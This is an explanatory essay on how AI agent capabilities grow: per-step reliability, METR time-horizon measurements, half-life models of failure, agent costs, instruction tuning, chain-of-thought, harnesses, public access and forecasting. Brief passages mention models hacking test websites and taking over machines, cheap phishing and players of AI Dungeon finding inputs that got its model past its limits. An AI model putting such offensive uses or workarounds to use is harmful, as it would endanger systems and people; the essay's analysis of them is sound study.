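Suppose an agent has to carry out *n* steps in a row. It succeeds at each with probability *p*, and its chance at one step doesn't depend on how the others went. It then completes the whole task with probability

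$$P = p^n$$

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Number of steps it has an even chance of completing | Chance of completing 20 steps with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 7 | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 14 | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 99.8% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95 to 99 per cent more than doubles its chance of completing a 20-step task, because it makes only a fifth as many mistakes. Someone who tested it on ten separate steps would hardly notice the difference, since it would usually get all ten right either way. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can complete in a row.

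The same formula explains jumps in exact-match scores, which a finer score may remove. But an agent that fails at the last step of an attack doesn't get the data, however a researcher scores the attempt, so the sudden change in what agents can achieve is real.

Some long work is just many separate short tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems. Each answer is useful even if the others are wrong, so METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is instead debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

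### Retries and recovery

An agent that can retry a failed step is much more likely to finish a long task. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of completing 20 steps from 12 per cent to 82 per cent. This assumes that the agent notices every failure, that failures do no damage, and that the second try is as likely to work as the first. If the agent notices only half its failures, the chance is 32 per cent. An agent could therefore become much better at long tasks just by learning to check its work.

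Repeating the whole task also helps, as it did for GPT-4 on the test websites, if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. But attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with that last group.

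Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments that showed this effect in models that answer without first reasoning at length. When Qwen3, an open model, reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. A model asked to reconsider sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### METR's time horizons

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, 66 of them short new ones and the rest from two existing collections. Most involve programming, machine learning or computer security. METR paid skilled people to do them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful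 times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR had no reliable times, it used estimates.

Agents then attempt the tasks, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

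GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is about seven doublings in 49 months, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2's figure is rough because METR's shortest tasks also take about two seconds.

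Individual models followed the trend less neatly. GPT-4's horizon was eight times as long as GPT-3.5's, or three doublings, and the public got access to the two models less than four months apart. By this measure, too, progress looked more sudden to users than it did in the long-term trend.

A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon requires more improvement at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's four-minute horizon was near the start of the range where difficulty hardly increased, so modest improvements in later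 models could have lengthened the horizon considerably.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. By then its tests contained few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, which made long horizons hard to measure. Timothy B. Lee reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

METR has since added longer and harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as Kwa and colleagues had found.

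### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Its horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

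$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent with a five-minute horizon succeeds at a one-hour task 0.02 per cent of the time, because the task is twelve half-lives long. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and one with a 27-hour horizon 97 per cent. The table also shows the results if the failure rate falls as the task goes on.

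| Agent's horizon | Success on a one-hour task, constant failure rate | Success on a one-hour task, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.02% | 5% |
| 15 minutes | 6% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% |
| 27 hours | 97% | 91% |

With a constant failure rate, most of the change in success on this task comes as the horizon doubles three times, from 15 minutes to 2 hours. Those doublings take 21 months at one every seven months, or about 11 months at the current rate. The horizon grows just as fast before and after, but success on the task changes much less.

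Ord judged, without a formal test, that his formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although his has one adjustable number and METR's has two. His formula predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time is about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. In March 2026, the month it corrected an error in its analysis, METR gave about 20 and 55 minutes, which is closer to a third. The formula fitted Claude Opus 4.5 badly. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, gave that model's figures as 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about one eleventh.

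People did not follow the formula either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours, which is far more often than a constant failure rate would predict. They may be better at recovering from mistakes, but METR's results combine people of different abilities, which would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

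Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

$$P = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives them as around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. As models improved, their failure rates fell but *k* changed little. With *k* below 1, an agent starts completing an hour-long task sooner than under Ord's original formula but takes longer to become reliable at it, so the change is less sudden.

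The choice of curve matters most for work that needs near-perfect reliability. If its failure rate were constant, an agent with a 27-hour horizon could do tasks of about 23 minutes with 99 per cent reliability. With *k* at 0.6, that falls to about 84 seconds. METR's curve gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, according to Ord, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right.

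These curves also cannot show how agents fail during a task. Suppose agents have a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. They would complete 47 per cent of one-hour tasks and 44 per cent of two-hour ones. A single half-life would predict a fall from 47 to 22 per cent. The failure rate would seem to decline with task length even though it was constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, and Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like Hamilton's are compatible with a constant or even a rising failure rate.

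Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether agents become more reliable as they work, because they show how much of the variation in success comes from differences between tasks. Ruiqi Zhao used METR's repeated attempts and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, the results suggested that the rate rose during at least part of a task. On the newer tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The calculation assumes that separate attempts are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Hamilton's curve is a reasonable way to predict success rates, but it's weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

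### When does an agent pay for itself?

People will use an unreliable agent if its successes are worth more than the total cost of its attempts. If an attempt costs *c*, a success is worth *V* and failures do no harm, the agent is profitable when its success rate is above *c*/*V*.

Suppose an hour-long job is worth $60 to a company, and each attempt costs $15 in computing and checking. The company breaks even at a success rate of 25 per cent. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a 15-minute horizon loses about $11 per attempt on average, one with a 30-minute horizon breaks even, and one with a one-hour horizon makes $15. The company would have no use for the first agent and might give the last one every such job, though their horizons are only two doublings apart. A fall in the cost of each attempt could have the same effect without any improvement in the agent.

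If a failed attempt did $180 of damage, the company would need an 81 per cent success rate to break even, which would require a horizon of over three hours. Activities in which failure is cheap can therefore spread much earlier. A phisher, for example, loses only a few cents on an unanswered email.

An agent's cost per success rises on longer tasks because each attempt costs more and a larger share of attempts fail. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of these costs, compares them with the cost of human labour, assuming that the latter grows in proportion to the length of the task. An agent can therefore be much cheaper than a person on short tasks but more expensive on long ones. As the agent's horizon grows, it becomes worth using for a wider range of jobs.

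A more reliable agent can cost more per success than a less reliable one. In a small test by the news site VentureBeat, four models each made 15 attempts to repair faults in a real program. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 10 times and cost $8.90 per success, including its failed attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded only four times but cost 25 cents per success, as Playtech reported in *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*. These figures leave out the cost of paying someone to check the failures, which could easily make DeepSeek the more expensive of the two. None of the four models repaired the hardest fault in three attempts each.

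### Work that is harder to score

METR's tasks mostly involve software and, unlike most jobs, come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Agents also did worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it. Similarly, Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

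METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

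OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the research tasks that OpenAI staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rates fall more slowly with length than Ord's original formula predicts, because squaring the success rate when the length doubles would give 21 per cent for the longer tasks. But the longer tasks may also be different kinds of work, and success rates vary widely by kind. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

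If the failure rate is constant, these figures imply that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work nearly doubled in seven months, about half as fast as on METR's tasks. If *k* is 0.6 instead, it nearly tripled.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend to the latest models would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks using hired people who are new to each one. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, which would leave a gap of three- or fourfold.

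## How much came from better use of models and wider access to them?

People can get more out of a language model after its main training, so its abilities can seem to grow even though nobody has built a bigger model. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found several inexpensive ways to do this, and one method alone often raised test scores more than five times the training compute would have. Most of these methods worked well only with large models. In the same years, OpenAI went from offering its models through a waiting list to offering one on a free website. This wider access explains much of the public's surprise in the winter of 2022, but not why GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3.5 could not.

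### Training a model to follow instructions

GPT-3 learned to continue text, and a likely continuation isn't always what the user wants, so it sometimes treated the start of a news article as a tweet and wrote replies to it. In instruction tuning, developers train a finished model a little more, on tasks phrased as instructions.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave a Google model of 137 billion parameters extra training on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions. Before testing the model on one kind of task, they left all tasks of that kind out of the extra training. With no worked examples in the input, the tuned model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The extra training used about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training data. It helped little with finishing incomplete sentences, which the model had already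 been trained to do.

OpenAI added human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
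3. The tuned GPT-3 answered another set of prompts and the reward model scored its answers. An algorithm then adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the tuned model also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's input included worked examples, so careful prompting could provide some of the benefit of tuning.

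The raters judged how well each answer served the user, on prompts much like those in the tuning data, so their ratings don't mean that the small model knew more. Tuning at first made the models worse at some reading and translation tests. It did reduce invention. When a task called for an answer based only on the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But the original GPT-3 could already summarise computer code and answer questions about it if the user prompted it carefully. For tasks like these, tuning mainly made an existing ability easier to use.

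### Writing out the reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting needs no further training. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt that show the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 when its examples showed only answers, but when they also showed reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

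*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. The GPT-3 models in the table are probably the tuned versions.

| Model | Parameters | Correct, answer only | Correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
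| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Writing out their reasoning tripled the largest models' scores but lowered those of small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. This may be another task where one bad step is enough to spoil the answer.

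The researchers also tested whether the method works only because a model does more computation when it writes more before answering. They had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and the results were no better than when the models answered directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The model has to write useful steps and then build on them. On problems with only one step, the method made little difference or made results worse.

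Success can also depend on who writes the prompt. Two of the researchers could not get a model to reverse a list of five items, however they worded the reasoning. A third wrote a prompt that let the model do it perfectly. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly when someone finds the right prompt.

### Tools and agent programs

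A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews many techniques of this kind. One example is Toolformer, a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters that its developers tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Its tools also included a translation program, but its translations hardly improved.

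The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the program that runs an agent a harness. It passes commands to tools, writes the model's prompts and keeps track of what has happened so far. AutoGPT, a free harness that became popular in April 2023, prompts GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out. Another harness, Reflexion, gives GPT-4 the result of its last attempt, prompts it to describe how it could have done better, and adds the answer to the next prompt.

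LATS, a more elaborate program, has a model try several actions at each point, estimates how promising each one is and explores the best further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the older GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, but LATS used about 80 times as much computing per problem. Short programming problems also suit LATS because it can run the code and check whether it works.

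Programs like Reflexion depend on the model's ability to use criticism, which small models largely lacked. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers asked GPT-3 models of four sizes to remove offensive words from a sentence using written feedback. The two smallest succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 9 per cent and the largest 38.5 per cent. The largest InstructGPT model did no better than the largest GPT-3 model, so the skill did not come from tuning.

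Harnesses, the programs that run models as agents, still make a large difference. In 2026 experiments by Probst, Happe and Cito, hints and a better harness together made two small open models about eight times as likely to take over a machine, without changing the models' parameters. Letting a model process more text also helped in the UK AI Security Institute's network tests.

### What these methods are worth in compute

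A ten-point gain in maths and a ten-point gain in translation are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the technique. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

*C* is the compute used to train the model that uses the technique, and *C′* is the compute needed to train an equally good model without it. In the maths scores above, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, while the 540-billion version scored 17.9 per cent without doing so. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times as much compute. The gain from written reasoning was therefore more than nine.

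| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the input | Language understanding | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Written reasoning | School maths and others | more than 9 | up to 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Facts, maths and dates | more than 20 | unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | School maths | more than 26 | 200 times |
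| Agent program (LATS) | Short programming problems | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Instruction tuning with human ratings | Following instructions | more than 3,900 | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the review improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and any extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about 13 months and a twentyfold increase about two years. Someone who adopts a new technique gets its whole gain at once on the tasks it suits.

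The individual figures are very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors had reason to choose tests that favoured their own methods. Many are lower bounds, but some are probably too high. The largest PaLM had too little training text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When the researchers used results from newer models, they found smaller gains from written reasoning. The figure for LATS also depends on a guess that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for either model.

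A high figure can also mean only that extra compute does little for the task. This is probably the main reason for the 3,900, because making GPT-3 bigger barely improved its ability to follow instructions, and the test measured exactly what the tuning was meant to improve. InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language tests. The measure can't be used for tasks such as browsing the web, which no model can do without tools, however large. Multiplying the gains from several techniques is also unreliable, because one technique is likely to fix some of the same mistakes as another.

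These gains also depended on scale. In the first instruction-tuning experiments, tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on new kinds of task but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Written reasoning likewise became useful with scale, and it made the difference between model sizes look much more abrupt. Between the 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, maths scores rose by 12 points without written reasoning and by 44 with it.

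### From a waiting list to a free chatbot

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let other developers' software send text to the model and receive its reply, but did not let the public download the model. In June 2020 the API was in a free private trial due to last two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2020) announced that tens of thousands had applied to use it by September. The waiting list lasted until November 2021.

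In March 2021, GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). But few members of the public used the model directly. They were more likely to encounter it as a feature of someone else's product.

ChatGPT changed that within days. OpenAI had tuned it by much the same method as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. Before the release, some staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an article that Willison (2023) quotes. The actual number was at least one million.

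The chat window also helped people get more out of the model. Someone who disliked an answer could say so and get another, without learning to write prompts. Millions of people were soon trying different requests and posting the best results online, so they found abilities that a few thousand developers might have missed.

Prices fell quickly too. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling the model behind ChatGPT to developers for $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what its other GPT-3.5 models cost. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the company had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 per cent since December. In a forum post, minimaxir wrote that OpenAI had already cut prices once, from $60 to $20, and thought this had made consumer apps affordable even before ChatGPT.

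Suppose an app's typical user uses 300,000 tokens a month. The developer would have paid $18 a month for that user at the oldest price, $6 at the next and 60 cents from March 2023. If the user pays $5 a month, only the last price leaves a profit. Many such products could then appear at about the same time, and customers would see what looked like new abilities, although only the price had changed. OpenAI also stopped reviewing apps before their launch, which removed another delay.

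That same month, people gained access to a capable model that no company controlled. Meta had offered the weights (trained parameters) of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, but early in March somebody posted a copy publicly online. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 8 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's. Users could now run such a model privately, with no fee per token and no company to refuse their requests. Criminals whom OpenAI would have blocked gained access that week to an ability that had existed for years.

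Open weights also let outsiders tune models. One team trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the result, Orca, roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. The tuning took about 2.5 per cent as much compute as LLaMA's original training. A model trained by imitation may do well only on the kinds of task it has seen, though Orca seemed fairly general.

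In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the board that he wanted to release, before a competitor did, a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in a lawsuit.

### Was it mostly a matter of access?

The surprise at ChatGPT came largely from easier use and wider access. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), the people who built ChatGPT said it was not a fundamentally more capable model than its predecessors. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said its scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different, but it was more accessible and easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

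The best evidence for the access explanation comes from 2022. From January, developers could use a model tuned to follow instructions without joining a waiting list, but the public took little notice. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November, mainly added a free website and training in conversation.

But wider access can't fully explain ChatGPT's impact. Liam Fedus, another member of the team, told Heaven that the conversational data had made a big difference. OpenAI also released an improved GPT-3.5 model to developers two days before ChatGPT. It handled more complex instructions and wrote better long texts, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. The model available since 2020 was the untuned GPT-3, which lost 85 per cent of its comparisons with the tuned version. If OpenAI had put that model on a free website in 2020, its prose would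 have impressed many people, but they would have found it much harder to use. Nobody tried this, so it is impossible to say how much smaller the reaction would have been.

Wider access mattered a great deal for voice cloning, where ElevenLabs' public release set off the scandal of January 2023, and for phishing, which depends heavily on the price of a message. Access explains much less of the progress in hacking. GPT-3.5 had been open to anyone for over a year when Fang and colleagues tested it on their websites, yet GPT-4 exploited far more of the flaws with the same tools, documents and number of attempts. Much of GPT-4's lead, however, depended on the documents and detailed instructions.

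## Could the jumps have been predicted?

In 2018, researchers foresaw voice impersonation, automated spear phishing and automated hacking, but expected them to come from other kinds of software. Forecasters who had to name a score and a date were often badly wrong. Developers can now use far smaller models to predict a model's loss and some of its scores. But predicting scores this way requires small models that already succeed at the task occasionally, or that can learn it with some extra training.

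### What researchers expected in 2018

Twenty-six researchers wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) after a workshop in Oxford. The report covered technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within the next five years, a period that ended in February 2023.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that looked five years ahead, noted that companies were already selling software that learned to imitate a person's voice. It said there was no obvious reason why the results could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service in January 2023, a month before the five years were up. In 2025, listeners could still tell a few clones from real voices.

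Building on the 2016 Twitter experiment, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that software would take over the research and writing for phishing, so that attackers could send tailored messages in bulk, perhaps even in languages they didn't speak. GPT-3 was writing test phishing emails by 2021, but nobody demonstrated a campaign that automated the research, writing and sending of full emails until 2024.

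They were most cautious about hacking. They thought AI tools might do much better than earlier automated tools, and eventually better than people, "though perhaps not for some time". GPT-4 broke into simple test websites a year after the period they covered ended, and no model took over a whole simulated company network until 2026.

Brundage and colleagues were less successful in predicting how AI would improve hacking. They expected attackers to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In one of their scenarios, criminals use neural networks to improve fuzzing, a method that finds flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of different inputs. Instead, the most important advance in hacking came from general-purpose language models, which anyone watching only specialised attack software would have missed.

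The 2018 predictions are also hard to score because Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Their list also included a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a government minister. A long list of plausible dangers is likely to contain some that come true, so we learn less from it than from a forecast with a probability and a deadline.

### Forecasting contests

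In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any program would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems that need a written answer. Two others do not involve language. One tests whether a program recognises actions in videos, and the other tests whether it recognises pictures altered to fool it.

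| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the result. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside these ranges, and the other two fell inside. On MATH, where the record had been 6.9 per cent, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50 until 2025.

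The new MATH record came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Google published it on the day the forecast closed. If Google had published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When a score moves in jumps, a forecast for a fixed date can be badly wrong even if the forecaster has a good idea of what is coming.

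The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per forecaster for each benchmark, so some people may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid a group of experienced forecasters around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50 per cent. Researchers had not yet published chain-of-thought prompting when the contest began, so the forecasters were extrapolating from scores achieved without one of the main methods that would soon produce record results.

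Some forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared several sets of forecasts for June 2023, when the records were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU. Both results fell well within the ranges he had forecast, and Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind did well on MATH but missed again on MMLU, with a middle estimate of only 72.5 per cent. Steinhardt had said publicly that this was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2 per cent.

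He had made his forecasts by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. For MATH, he identified most of them but forgot that developers usually train bigger models on more text. His success is encouraging, but it covers only two benchmarks.

Part of the surprise at a new model comes from the company's secrecy about it. One contest participant commented that they had not made a prediction because they had known GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did.

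More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on a test of repairing real software, but the result was 80.9. They underestimated progress in hacking, expecting the record on Cybench, the benchmark taken from hacking contests, to rise from 35 to 62 per cent when it reached 82. Their middle forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was almost exact, at 40 per cent against a result of 40.7.

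### What developers can know in advance

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers can predict a model's loss without knowing which particular abilities will come with it. A developer can use a scaling law to work out how much computing a given loss will require, which makes a huge training run a safer investment. Companies therefore have good reason to build larger models even though nobody can say in advance what those models will do.

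Some abilities also remain unknown after training, because people can type anything into a language model and nobody can test every input. Forecasters can't predict how well a model will do on a test that nobody has thought of. The fantasy game *AI Dungeon*, for example, used a version of GPT-3 tuned for role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject.

One of Ganguli and colleagues' examples of an abrupt ability is weaker than the others. At 68 billion parameters, Google's program-writing models solved 6 per cent of problems, and at 138 billion they solved 13 per cent, so the score roughly doubled when the size doubled. A score that always doubled with size would look flat and then steep on a chart of model sizes, but it would be easy to predict from small models if the test were precise enough.

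OpenAI put prediction to the test with GPT-4. To predict the final loss, the company trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where *C* is the training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used. It made the prediction soon after GPT-4's training began, and the result was very close.

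OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. For this it used the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and found that

$$-\text{average of }\log(\text{pass rate}) \approx \alpha C^{-k}$$

where α and *k* are positive constants. To see how this works for a single problem, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.6.

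| Compute | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 41% |

A tester who gave each model one attempt would probably see the first three fail and might conclude that the ability appeared suddenly in one of the last two. Measuring the first two pass rates precisely would be enough to predict the rest.

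The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. The company said its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. This is impressive evidence because OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. But it covers a single type of task, and outsiders learned of the predictions at the same time as the results.

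OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave a test called Hindsight Neglect as an example. In this test, a model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds. Suppose someone stakes $10 on a coin toss that could win them $100, and loses. The bet was still good, so the right answer is yes. The test is difficult because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, every worked example in the input shows a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. A model can learn from these to judge by the outcome, which gives the wrong answer for the coin toss.

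Performance on this test got worse as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would therefore have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse, however precise OpenAI's measurements were.

### Measuring very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a way to measure the tiny pass rates that this kind of prediction needs. Their method, PASSUNTIL, has a model attempt a problem again and again until it has succeeded once or twice, or has used up a limit of around 100,000 attempts. The estimated pass rate is

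$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

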